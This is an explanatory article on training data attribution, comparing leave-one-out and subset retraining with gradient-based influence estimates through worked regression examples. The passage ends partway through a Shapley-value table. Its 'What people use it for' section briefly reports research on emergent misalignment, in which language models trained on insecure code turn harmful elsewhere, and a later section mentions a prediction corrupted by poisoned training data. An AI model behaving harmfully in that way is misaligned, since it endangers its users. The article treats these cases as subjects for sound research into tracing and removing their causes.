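# Measuring the effect of training examples by repeated retraining, compared with gradient-based methods

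## Explaining a prediction by its training examples

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that measures how individual training examples affect a trained model's behaviour. Training adjusts the internal numbers of a model, such as an image classifier or a chatbot, until its outputs fit a large collection of examples. Attribution starts from one prediction and identifies the examples that made it more or less likely.

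In the 1970s and 1980s, the statistician Dennis Cook and others studied how far a single odd data point could shift a regression, on datasets as small as 24 points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied this approach to neural networks, and a large literature followed. The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so most practical methods estimate the effect from derivatives instead. It is still unclear how far to trust these estimates and when retraining is worth the extra compute.

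### Two ways to explain a misclassified photograph

Most explanations of a prediction identify parts of the input. A saliency map, for instance, marks the pixels of a photograph to which the classifier's output is most sensitive. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say such methods are useful for debugging and a first audit, but that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Koh and Liang point out that these methods also explain a prediction in terms of the model without explaining where the model came from, a limit that better maps would not remove.

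*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a standard image classifier that was trained further on photographs of animals. It misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. A saliency map could show which pixels mattered for the "deer" answer, but that would tell a developer very little about what to fix.

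Yeh and colleagues scored the training images instead. An image's score was large if it resembled the test photograph in the network's last layer of features and had also strongly affected the network's final parameters. A negative score meant that the image had made the network less likely to answer "antelope". The same four training images had some of the most negative scores for all 12 mistakes. All four show antelopes but are labeled as another animal, such as zebra or elephant. The network probably learned from these labels to suppress "antelope" whenever small antelopes appear next to something big. Yeh and colleagues suggested removing such images or allowing more than one label per photograph.

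This explanation is far more useful than a highlighted patch of fur, but it is unproven. Yeh and colleagues do not report retraining the model without the four images, and the training set contained 863 other photographs with the correct label "antelope". The scores cannot show whether such retraining would remove the 12 mistakes or the network would still answer "deer".

Koh and Liang studied a model whose errors had a known cause, because they had planted it in the training data. They trained the model to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using records of about 20,000 people. The data originally included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not returned, so three of the remaining four had, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal why, because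 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang picked a misjudged child and scored every training patient's influence on that prediction, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else.

### What people use it for

- Debugging labels: Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset and simulated a reviewer, who found the flipped ones faster by checking influential emails first than by checking at random or by highest loss.
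- Tracing unwanted behaviour: a language model trained on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can turn harmful in unrelated areas ("emergent misalignment"), and Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, reduced the harm by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining.
- Valuing data: *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) lists pricing and auditing among the uses, since anyone who wants to pay data owners by contribution needs a measure of contribution.
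- Studying memorisation: researchers can define how far a model has memorised an example as that example's effect on the model's prediction for itself.

The second use now extends to pre-training, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of the internal features behind emergent misalignment and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination.

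These uses need different amounts of accuracy. A rough ranking is enough for finding bad labels, because a person checks each flagged example anyway. A payment scheme needs more accuracy because it has no such check. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) says that people who deploy one popular group of methods cannot tell how large the error is in a given case.

### The basic terms

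A training example is one item in the training set. For a classifier, it is an input and its label, such as a photograph and the word "zebra". The usual notation is $z_i$ for the $i$-th example and $n$ for the number of examples.

The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is a search for parameter values that make the loss small, where the loss measures how badly a prediction fits the label. For classifiers, the loss is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

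The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The training procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient, moves every parameter a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times. A training run is the process from starting parameters to finished model, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during the run. The seed fixes the run's random choices, mainly the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so training on the same data with a different seed produces a somewhat different model.

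The query is the thing to explain, and consists of an input and a number measured on it. It must include a number because the question "why did it answer deer?" doesn't specify a quantity. The number could be the loss on the antelope photograph, a logit (the raw score the model gives one class before converting scores into probabilities), or a margin (the gap between the correct class's score and its competitors').

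The choice of which quantity to measure can change how training examples rank. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked with a small classifier of clothing images and computed exactly how one extra training step on each example would change the loss and the logit for a query. Ranking the examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the logit. Because the effects were computed exactly, both rankings were correct, and they differed only because they measured different quantities.

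### The counterfactual question

What would the model have predicted if this training example had never been there? Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use a notation that makes the question precise. Give every training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means the example counts as usual, 0 means it is absent, and 2 means it counts double. The list of all $n$ weights, $w$, then describes a dataset. (These weights belong to the examples. They have nothing to do with the model's parameters, which the literature often calls weights as well.)

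The training algorithm $A$ turns $w$ into a finished model $A(w)$. Everything else about the set-up, such as the network's architecture and the size of the training steps, sits inside $A$. Measuring the query on the finished model gives a single number, $f(w)$. Write $\mathbf{1}$ for the dataset in which every weight is 1, and $\mathbf{1}_{-i}$ for the same dataset with the $i$-th weight set to 0. The effect of example $z_i$ on the query is

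$$f(\mathbf{1}_{-i}) - f(\mathbf{1}).$$

This is the leave-one-out effect. If $f$ is a loss, a positive value means the prediction gets worse without the example, so the example helped, and a negative value means it hurt.

As a toy example, suppose the training set is the three numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is the value with the smallest total squared error on them, which is their average, 3. The query is a new data point whose true value is 2, and the measured number is the squared error on it, which is $(3-2)^2 = 1$.

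| Example removed | New average | New loss on the query | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | +3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2.25 | +1.25 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

The 6 hurt this prediction, and the other two examples helped it. The 1 helped most, even though the 2 matches the query exactly, because the 1 offsets the 6. An example's effect depends on what else is in the training set, and its similarity to the query predicts that effect poorly.

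Here $f$ has a formula, so we can work out the effects by hand. For a neural network, $f$ has no such formula, and in general the only way to find $f(w)$ is to train a model on $w$.

With real models, the result of training also depends on the random seed. If two runs on identical data give different models, $f(w)$ is not a single number, and a difference between two runs may have nothing to do with the missing example. Ilyas and Engstrom separate two questions that people tend to confuse: how a newly trained model would behave without the example, averaged over many seeds, and how this particular model would have turned out without it, given the same starting parameters and data order. A developer with a misbehaving model often wants to answer the second question, but most methods address the first.

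The other complication is that the effect of one example can depend on which others are present. $w$ can contain several zeros, so $f(w)$ also covers the removal of any group. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) reports that a group of related examples often has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects. The four antelope photographs are a plausible case, because removing one leaves three that train the model to make the same mistake.

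### Two families of methods

Hammoudeh and Lowd sort the main methods into two families. Retraining-based methods compute $f(w)$ by actually training models. They train one model on each of several altered training sets, which may lack a single example or a random half of the data, and compare the query's measured number across the models. This requires no assumptions about the model, so it works for both decision trees and neural networks. The result is an observation of what happens when the data change, apart from noise due to the seed. The drawback is having to train all those models.

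Gradient-based methods start from one or a few trained models and use derivatives of the loss to estimate how $f$ would change if the weights changed. The best known use the influence function, the slope of $f$ with respect to one example's weight. In *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss*, Deng, Tang and Ma (2024) got close to the results of leave-one-out retraining on tasks such as survival analysis and search ranking, and did so up to 1,000 times faster.

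However, the slope only approximates the effect of removing an example. In the toy model, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight of the 6 is 2, so a straight-line estimate puts the effect of removing it at −2. The true effect is −0.75. The estimate has the right sign but is far too large, because deleting one example out of three is a big change. Deleting one out of 50,000 is a much smaller change, so the estimate has a better chance of being accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that gradient-based methods make strong assumptions, some of which are known to be false for deep networks.

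The boundary between retraining and gradient-based methods is slightly unclear. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists TRAK, which averages gradient-based scores over a small number of separately trained models, under retraining. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) classes it as a variant of the influence function. The second classification seems better, since TRAK's scores come from derivatives and the extra models only make them more stable.

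### Why the training run is the unit of cost

The training run is a better unit for comparing these methods than hours or dollars, which both change with the hardware and the size of the model. Training takes nearly all the compute in a retraining-based method, since measuring a query on a trained model takes a single forward calculation. Hammoudeh and Lowd count this way, treating the compute for one run as fixed and multiplying it by the number of models. To include runs on part of the data, the unit can be the run-equivalent, the compute of one run on the full training set, so that a run on half the data counts as one half. The same unit works for gradient-based methods, whose calculations also take some fraction or multiple of the compute of a run.

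Counting training runs leaves out storage, which *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) lists among the burdens of gradient-based methods. It also leaves out the number of queries. Removing each of 50,000 training images in turn takes 50,001 runs, including the one on the full set, which is far too many for explaining one photograph. But anyone who keeps the 50,001 models can explain the next photograph without more training.

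## Leaving out one example and retraining

The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the difference in results between training with it and training without it. For a simple regression, a formula gives this difference exactly, without a second fit. For a neural network, the exact answer requires a second training run, and because the random seed also changes the result, one such run provides little evidence of the example's effect.

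Statisticians were leaving out data points long before anyone did it with neural networks. Starting in 1949, Maurice Quenouille recomputed estimates with one observation missing at a time to assess their bias and variability. John Tukey extended the method in 1958 and named it the jackknife, after the rough-and-ready pocket knife. The jackknife combines all the recomputed estimates to assess the original one. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, instead examined each recomputed estimate separately to find which data point had influenced the result.

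### A line through three points

Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) and fit a straight line through the origin, $y = \beta x$. Least squares picks the slope with the smallest total squared error, which is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j}{\sum_j x_j^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.64.$$

The query is the line's prediction at $x = 2$, which is 3.29. Without (3, 6), the other two points lie exactly on the line $y = x$, so the slope is 1 and the prediction is 2.00. Removing the point lowers the prediction by 1.29, so its leave-one-out effect is −1.29. (The measured number here is a prediction and not a loss, so the sign gives a direction and doesn't say whether the point helped.)

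| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | New prediction | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.64 | 0.07 | 3.38 | +0.10 |
| (2, 2) | −1.29 | 0.29 | 3.80 | +0.51 |
| (3, 6) | +1.07 | 0.64 | 2.00 | −1.29 |

The residual is the vertical distance from the fitted line to the point. The point (2, 2) lies farther from the line than (3, 6) does, but its effect is less than half as large because it has less leverage. Leverage measures how strongly a point's position lets it affect the fitted line. Here it is the point's share of the sum of squared x-values, $h_i = x_i^2 / \sum_j x_j^2$, so the point whose x-value is farthest from zero has the most.

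Cook found the same thing in a regression on real data, which related total employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. Dropping 1951 moved the coefficients most, although 1956 was the worst outlier and 1951 did not have the largest leverage. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War.

### The leverage shortcut

Refitting the line three times is no trouble, but Cook worried that a measure based on deletion would seem to require $n + 1$ regressions. It requires one. Write $S = \sum_j x_j^2$ and let $e_i = y_i - \hat\beta x_i$ be the residual of point $i$ in the full fit. Removing the point subtracts one term from each of the two sums in the slope:

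$$\hat\beta_{-i} = \frac{\sum_j x_j y_j - x_i y_i}{S - x_i^2}.$$

The full fit satisfies $\sum_j x_j y_j = \hat\beta S$, so the numerator equals $\hat\beta (S - x_i^2) - x_i e_i$. Dividing through and using $x_i^2 = h_i S$ gives

$$\hat\beta_{-i} - \hat\beta = -\frac{x_i \, e_i}{S\,(1 - h_i)}.$$

Multiplying this by the query's $x$ gives the change in the prediction. For (3, 6), the change is $-2 \times 3 \times 1.07 / (14 \times 0.357) = -1.29$, exactly what the second fit gave. Everything on the right-hand side comes from the fit to the full data.

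Each point pulls the fitted line towards itself, so its residual understates how badly the other points predict it. Dividing the residual by $1 - h_i$ corrects for this. For (3, 6), the division turns a residual of 1.07 into 3.00, which is the error of the line $y = x$ at $x = 3$.

With several input variables the algebra has the same form. Let $X$ be the table of inputs with one row $x_i$ per example, and $x_q$ the query's input. The leave-one-out effect on the prediction is then

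$$-\frac{x_q^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i \, e_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i,$$

and it is still exact, provided $h_i$ is below 1. A leverage of 1 means that the remaining examples no longer determine the fit.

This works because the fitted coefficients depend on the data through sums, and we can subtract one example's contribution from a sum. A trained network's parameters instead come from many thousands of steps, each starting from the parameters produced by the step before. An example in the first batch therefore changes the gradients of all the other examples from then on, so there is no single term to subtract afterwards.

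Treating the network as a big linear regression does not help much either. A regression with more parameters than examples can usually pass through every training point. Every residual is then 0 and every leverage is 1, so the formula gives 0/0.

The formula is still used as an approximation. TRAK, the gradient-based method that averages scores over several models, replaces the network with a linear model built from its gradients and compresses those gradients by random projection. Its full formula then includes a denominator of the form $1 - h_i$. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed each step in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, for models with fewer parameters than examples and a well-behaved loss. They found that the leave-one-out formula is accurate enough for the linear model, because its error shrinks like $n^{-3/2}$ while the effect itself shrinks only like $1/n$.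 The larger error comes from replacing the network with a linear model, and it can be as large as the effect.

### Two copies of the same example

Leave-one-out effects can understate the influence of duplicated examples. Suppose the dataset contains (3, 6) twice. The slope rises to 41/23, or about 1.78, and the prediction at $x = 2$ is 3.57. Removing one copy restores the original three points and lowers the prediction by only 0.28, to 3.29. Removing both copies lowers it by 1.57, to 2.00.

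The two single effects add up to 0.56, about a third of the effect of removing both copies together. The ranking changes too, because removing (2, 2) raises the prediction by 0.33, which puts it above the two copies in a list sorted by the size of the leave-one-out effect. Someone who wanted to know why the line is so steep would look at the wrong point first. With ten copies of (3, 6), removing one moves the prediction by about 0.01, and removing all ten moves it by 1.89.

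These numbers are all correct, because removing one of two copies changes very little while the other remains. But people who ask which data caused a prediction usually want to find both copies, and the leave-one-out effect of each can be close to zero. In real datasets, this problem rarely requires exact duplicates. Several photographs of the same scene, or one news story on forty websites, can cause it.

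Removing groups of examples would fix the problem, but it requires knowing which groups to remove. Retraining without each possible group is impractical, since 50,000 examples form about 1.25 billion pairs alone. Training on random subsets helps somewhat, because a subset sometimes contains one copy of a duplicated example without the other.

### Training noise

Fitting the regression twice gives the same line, but with a neural network the measured number varies from seed to seed. To measure the effect of an example, we have to distinguish it from this variation, which is called training noise.

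Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large the noise is. They drew 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and trained 40 networks with different seeds on each half, 12,000 runs in all. For a typical query photograph, the variance in the margin between seeds was 3.43 times the variance from the choice of half.

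The ratio was much lower for two language models, at 0.19 for BERT on matching questions to answers and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Each model started every run from the same pretrained parameters, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks started from scratch. That probably explains much of the gap, because random starting parameters seem to be the bigger source of noise.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured leave-one-out effects directly in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. To limit the computation, they reduced the datasets to 150 training images of three kinds of handwritten digit and 500 images from CIFAR-10. They left out each training image in turn and trained ten small networks without it, keeping the last five checkpoints of each run. They then tested whether the effect was distinguishable from zero for every pair of training image and query.

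The effect of leaving out one example was mostly undetectable. A p-value below 0.05 conventionally counts as a detectable effect. With different starting parameters in each run, the average p-value was 0.331 on the digits and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. When the starting parameters stayed fixed and only the batches varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. These figures are rough because five checkpoints from one run are too similar to count as five independent models, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

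The results also depended on the model's size and type. With fixed starting parameters, the average p-value on the digits was 0.025 for a two-layer network, 0.370 for a three-layer network, and 0.786 for a vision transformer with about as many trainable parameters as the three-layer network. In most of their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs with a stable effect, but not many, and they recommend using attribution only for such pairs. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because identifying a stable pair takes the repeated training that most people are trying to avoid.

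### How many runs it takes

Averaging over enough seeds removes the noise. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, worked out how much training this takes. They define the effect of example $z_i$ on a query as the probability that a model trained on the full dataset classifies the query correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without $z_i$ does, with both probabilities averaged over seeds.

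The count follows from the statistics of coin flips. Suppose models trained without $z_i$ get the query right with probability $p$. Each run contributes a 1 or a 0, with variance $p(1-p)$, and the average of $r$ independent runs has variance $p(1-p)/r$. For this average to have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs must be

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)}{\sigma^2},$$

which is of order $1/\sigma^2$. Each of the $n$ examples needs its own set of runs, because a model trained without $z_1$ says nothing about the absence of $z_2$. The total is therefore of order $n/\sigma^2$. With $n = 50{,}000$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, that is $50{,}000 \times 100$, or 5 million training runs. Including the factor $p(1-p)$, which is at most 1/4, brings the figure down to 1.25 million in the worst case, and nobody can afford that either.

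A standard deviation of 0.1 is small enough to detect an example that changes the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, but too large to detect one that changes it by 5. Detecting an effect ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. Feldman and Zhang mention that Carlini and colleagues had tried and failed to find single training images that affected single test images of handwritten digits, although Feldman and Zhang later showed that such pairs exist.

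Most effects are far smaller than 5 points. The $1/n$ result of Tong and colleagues implies that doubling the dataset roughly halves a typical effect. If the noise stays the same, each example then needs four times as many runs, and there are twice as many examples, so the total number of runs grows eightfold.

The CIFAR-10 measurements allow a rough estimate of how large the noise is compared with the effect of leaving out one photograph. If the effects of single photographs add up, each of the 50,000 photographs contributes about a quarter of its squared effect to the variance from choosing a random half, because the half includes or omits each one almost independently. Leaving out one photograph then produces about 1/12,500 of that variance, so the noise ratio rises from 3.43 to about 43,000. Shrinking the averaged noise to the size of a typical effect would take about 43,000 seeds per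 photograph, or about 2 billion runs for the whole dataset. The assumption that effects add up is crude, as the duplicated point showed, but the estimate would have to be too high by a factor of many thousands for the plan to be practical.

Feldman and Zhang avoided the $n/\sigma^2$ count by training on random subsets, so that every run provides information about every example, but as a result they measure a slightly different effect.

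### This model or the average model

A different way out is to stop the seed from varying. Write $f(\mathbf{w}, s)$ for the measured number after training on the dataset $\mathbf{w}$ with seed $s$. The fixed-seed effect of $z_i$ is

$$f(\mathbf{1}_{-i}, s) - f(\mathbf{1}, s),$$

and the average-over-seeds effect is

$$\mathbb{E}_s[f(\mathbf{1}_{-i}, s)] - \mathbb{E}_s[f(\mathbf{1}, s)].$$

Measuring the fixed-seed effect takes two runs, and the result contains no noise because everything except the example stays the same. Deleting the example would push later examples into different batches, so it is better to leave it in place and set its weight to 0.

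The two effects can differ a lot. Suppose that leaving out a photograph raises the margin on a query by 0.5 with one seed and lowers it by 0.4 with another. If the deployed model was trained with the first seed, including the photograph lowered that model's margin by 0.5. A developer who plans to delete the photograph and retrain with a new seed should expect the margin to rise by about 0.05, if those two seeds are typical. The average over seeds seems better for cleaning a dataset or paying the people who supplied it, since otherwise who gets paid would depend on one random seed.

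Averaging the fixed-seed effects over many seeds gives the average-over-seeds effect exactly. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a very accurate fixed-seed method could therefore estimate both effects. Their method, MAGIC, estimates fixed-seed effects without retraining. The average is not enough to determine the effect in a single run.

They also separate the error of any prediction into two parts. Let $\hat f(\mathbf{w})$ be a method's prediction of the measured number after training on $\mathbf{w}$. Averaged over seeds, its squared error is

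$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - f(\mathbf{w}))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat f(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(\mathbf{w}) - \mathbb{E}[f(\mathbf{w})])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

If retrained models have an average margin of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a method that predicts 2.3 has a reducible error of 0.09 and an irreducible error of 0.25. Even a perfect method, which predicts 2.0, has an error of 0.25, because the dataset does not determine the seed. With a fixed seed, the irreducible error is zero.

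Nguyen and colleagues are less convinced that "this model without this example" picks out a single model. They accept that one can hold the original model fixed, but argue that changing the dataset still leaves the retrained model ambiguous. They have a point, since setting a weight to 0 leaves a gap in some batches, and filling the gap with another example would be just as reasonable and would produce a different network. But adopting a convention works well enough for most purposes, as long as whoever reports the effect also reports the convention.

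### When many seeds reveal the effect

Noise also lowers correlations, which is how researchers usually compare a method's predictions with the results of retraining. Let $\rho$ be the correlation that a method would achieve against noise-free results, $\lambda$ the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, and $R$ the number of seeds averaged for each dataset. Vary and colleagues use a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

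$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}.$$

On CIFAR-10, with half the data missing and $\lambda = 3.43$, a perfect method would reach a correlation of 0.48 with one seed, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. For single photographs, where $\lambda$ is roughly 43,000, it would reach about 0.005 with one seed, which looks like complete failure.

In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues trained a small network on UCI Concrete, a public dataset for predicting the strength of concrete from eight properties of the mixture. They then removed single examples, retrained with many seeds, and recorded the network's output on one query. They compared these outputs with the predictions of unrolled differentiation, a gradient-based method that follows the training run step by step.

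For individual runs, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was close to 0, because the outputs varied widely between seeds and their distribution was almost the same whichever example was left out. But the average output over many seeds differed slightly depending on which example was left out, and the method had predicted those differences. The correlation between predicted and actual averages approached 90% as the number of seeds rose into the hundreds. The full-data models and the retrained models had independent seeds, so the result did not depend on matching runs by seed.

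Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". Earlier studies had taken low correlations with leave-one-out retraining as evidence against gradient-based methods, but this experiment shows that a good method can score near zero when each effect is measured from a single run. It does not show that noise explains every low score, and it tested only one query on a small network with three hidden layers and 580 training steps. Hundreds of runs per example are impractical for a large network, so it is hard to tell whether a low score there reflects a poor method or noise.

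### Effects on the spread

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the variation between seeds as part of what the data determine, rather than as noise to be averaged out. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible outputs, one for each seed, and removing an example can change the shape of that distribution as well as its mean. They call the study of such changes distributional training data attribution.

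Mlodozeniec and colleagues' clearest case is an artificial regression with one input variable. Removing the training point labelled $x_{30}$ shifted the average prediction at the query most. Removing $x_{31}$ shifted it only modestly, but the predictions of different runs, which had roughly agreed, then spread out sharply. A leave-one-out effect averaged over seeds would rank $x_{31}$ below $x_{30}$ and miss this change in spread. To detect it, they compared the distributions of predictions with and without each point by their Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move the outputs of one distribution to turn it into the other. By this measure, $x_{31}$ had the largest effect.

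They found the same kind of example among real images of handwritten digits. They used influence functions to pick out training images whose removal should reduce the variation between runs, and retraining confirmed the reduction. These images were different from the ones with the largest effect on the mean. Finding them could help a developer who is satisfied with a model's average behaviour but wants it to behave the same way every time it is trained.

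It is less certain how often the two kinds of effect disagree. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also took 20 random subsets of each dataset, each missing 10% of the examples, and ranked them by their effect on the mean and on the variance. The top two subsets in each ranking overlapped by 8% for concrete and 11% for digits, about what chance would produce. But the rankings used 50 seeds per subset, and a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about 20%, so some of the disagreement is probably training noise again.

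## Averaging over models trained on random subsets

Suppose every training run leaves out a random 30% of the training set instead of a single example. Each example is then missing from about 30% of the runs, and comparing the models trained with it to those trained without it gives its effect. The same runs can be used for every example, so the number of runs no longer grows with the size of the dataset.

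Feldman and Zhang used this design. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, describe the same idea as a randomised experiment in which each training example is a treatment. In a drug trial of this kind, each patient would take a random selection from twenty drugs, and researchers could estimate the effect of every drug from the same group of patients.

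### One set of runs for every example

Feldman and Zhang's algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ examples.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. For each training example, separate the models trained with it from the models trained without it.
4. For each query, compute the share of correct answers in each group and take the difference.

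If $I_k$ is the $k$-th subset and $h_k$ the model trained on it, the estimate for example $z_i$ is

$$\Pr_k[h_k \text{ correct} \mid i \in I_k] - \Pr_k[h_k \text{ correct} \mid i \notin I_k].$$

This estimates the example's subset-averaged influence, which is the average effect of adding it to a random set of $m-1$ other examples. With 4,000 models and subsets of 70%, about 2,800 models include a given photograph and 1,200 don't. If 2,520 of the 2,800 classify a query correctly and 480 of the 1,200 do, the estimated influence is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5.

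The two groups also differ in which other examples they contain. These differences are random and cancel on average, but they add some noise. This noise is probably small compared with the noise from seeds, since the choice of subset produced less than a quarter of the total variance in the CIFAR-10 measurements by Vary and colleagues.

Feldman and Zhang proved a limit on the error. Let $p$ be the smaller of $m/n$ and $1 - m/n$. The expected squared error of each estimate is at most

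$$\frac{1}{pt} + \frac{1}{(1-p)t} + \frac{e^{-pt/16}}{2}.$$

The first two terms come from averaging over a limited number of models trained with and without the example. The last term covers the unlikely case that one of these groups is much too small. The size of the dataset matters only through the ratio $m/n$.

For subsets of 70%, $p$ is 0.3. With 4,000 runs the bound is $1/1{,}200 + 1/2{,}800 \approx 0.0012$, so the standard deviation is at most about 0.035. With 2,000 runs it is at most about 0.049. The exponential term is negligible in both cases.

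These limits are conservative. By the variance formula for an average of coin flips, the difference between averages over 2,800 and 1,200 models has a standard deviation of at most about 0.017. To guarantee the same precision for each of 50,000 examples, leave-one-out retraining would need about 42 million runs instead of 4,000.

### Memorised examples and the queries that need them

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on handwritten digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs. Each ImageNet run took about 50 hours on eight graphics processors, so even with this much more efficient design, the ImageNet runs required some 800,000 processor-hours in total.

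They wanted to know why networks memorise. An example's memorisation score is its influence on the model's prediction for that same example. A score near 1 means that models almost always get the example right if they trained on it and almost never if they didn't. Photographs with scores near 0 looked typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled.

About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. So the memorised examples included useful ones, even though some had wrong labels.

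Feldman had earlier proposed an explanation. Many datasets contain a long tail of rare kinds of image, each with perhaps one or two examples. A model has to memorise these examples to do well on similar images later, and it can't tell them apart from mislabelled ones, so it memorises both. If this is right, the model should classify each of many test images correctly only because of a single training image.

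Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of a training image and a test image from the same class, where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 different test images, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image passed both thresholds.

Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But over 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of those showed similar-looking things from different series. These are better evidence for the long-tail theory than the near-duplicates, which are an artefact of how people collected the data.

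Feldman and Zhang checked the result on CIFAR-100 by retraining. They found 1,015 pairs of training and test images, removed the training images in those pairs (at most 2% of the training set), and trained 100 models on the rest. Average accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that drop came from the 888 test images in the pairs, as the influence estimates had predicted, with accuracy on those images falling from 72.1% to 45.4%.

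The estimates were also fairly repeatable. Two separate sets of 2,000 runs on CIFAR-100 yielded 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each list appeared in the other.

However, the method only detects large effects. CIFAR-100 had 18,099 training images with a memorisation score above 0.25. Each shares its class with 100 test images, giving about 1.8 million candidate pairs. Only one in 1,800 of these pairs passed the influence threshold. Many of the other pairs may have real effects of one or two percentage points, which 4,000 runs can't reliably distinguish from zero.

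### The effect on a smaller dataset

Reusing the runs means measuring an example's effect on models trained on smaller, random subsets of the data. On CIFAR-100, models trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with about 76% for the full set. A developer who wants to explain a prediction by the full model therefore gets an average over somewhat less accurate models, each trained without 15,000 of the full model's training images.

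Averaging over random subsets can exaggerate an example's importance. A photograph may be redundant in the full dataset because the dataset contains another very similar one, but in 30% of the subsets the similar photograph is missing and the model can learn what they share only from the first. This is an advantage for someone looking for duplicates.

Larger subsets come closer to leave-one-out retraining, but each example is then left out of fewer models. Under the bound, subsets of 99% of the training data need about 85,000 runs to guarantee the same precision as 4,000 runs at 70%. If each subset omits only one example, the number of runs needed is again proportional to $n$.

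Sometimes even a 70% subset is too large. Lin and colleagues studied a test photograph that a model misclassified because of poisoned training data. Removing up to half of the training set at random did not correct the error. The effect appeared only in subsets of about 10% to 50% of the training set, and nobody could have known that range in advance, so Lin and colleagues average the effect over several subset sizes. In most of their experiments, they included each example with a probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8.

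### The Shapley value

Giving every possible subset size the same weight leads to the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the earnings of a group among its members. Let $f(S)$ be the number measured on the query after training on a subset $S$. The Shapley value of example $z_i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}},$$

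where the sum runs over all subsets without $z_i$. The binomial coefficient counts the subsets of each size. Dividing by it averages the effect within each size, and the factor $1/n$ then averages over the $n$ sizes from 0 to $n-1$.

Take the three points from the regression example, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with the prediction at $x = 2$ as the measured number. No line can be fitted to an empty dataset, so let its prediction be 0. The other subsets require seven fits:

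| Training points | Prediction at $x = 2$ |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 2.00 |
| (2, 2) | 2.00 |
| (3, 6) | 4.00 |
| (1, 1), (2, 2) | 2.00 |
| (1, 1), (3, 6) | 3.80 |
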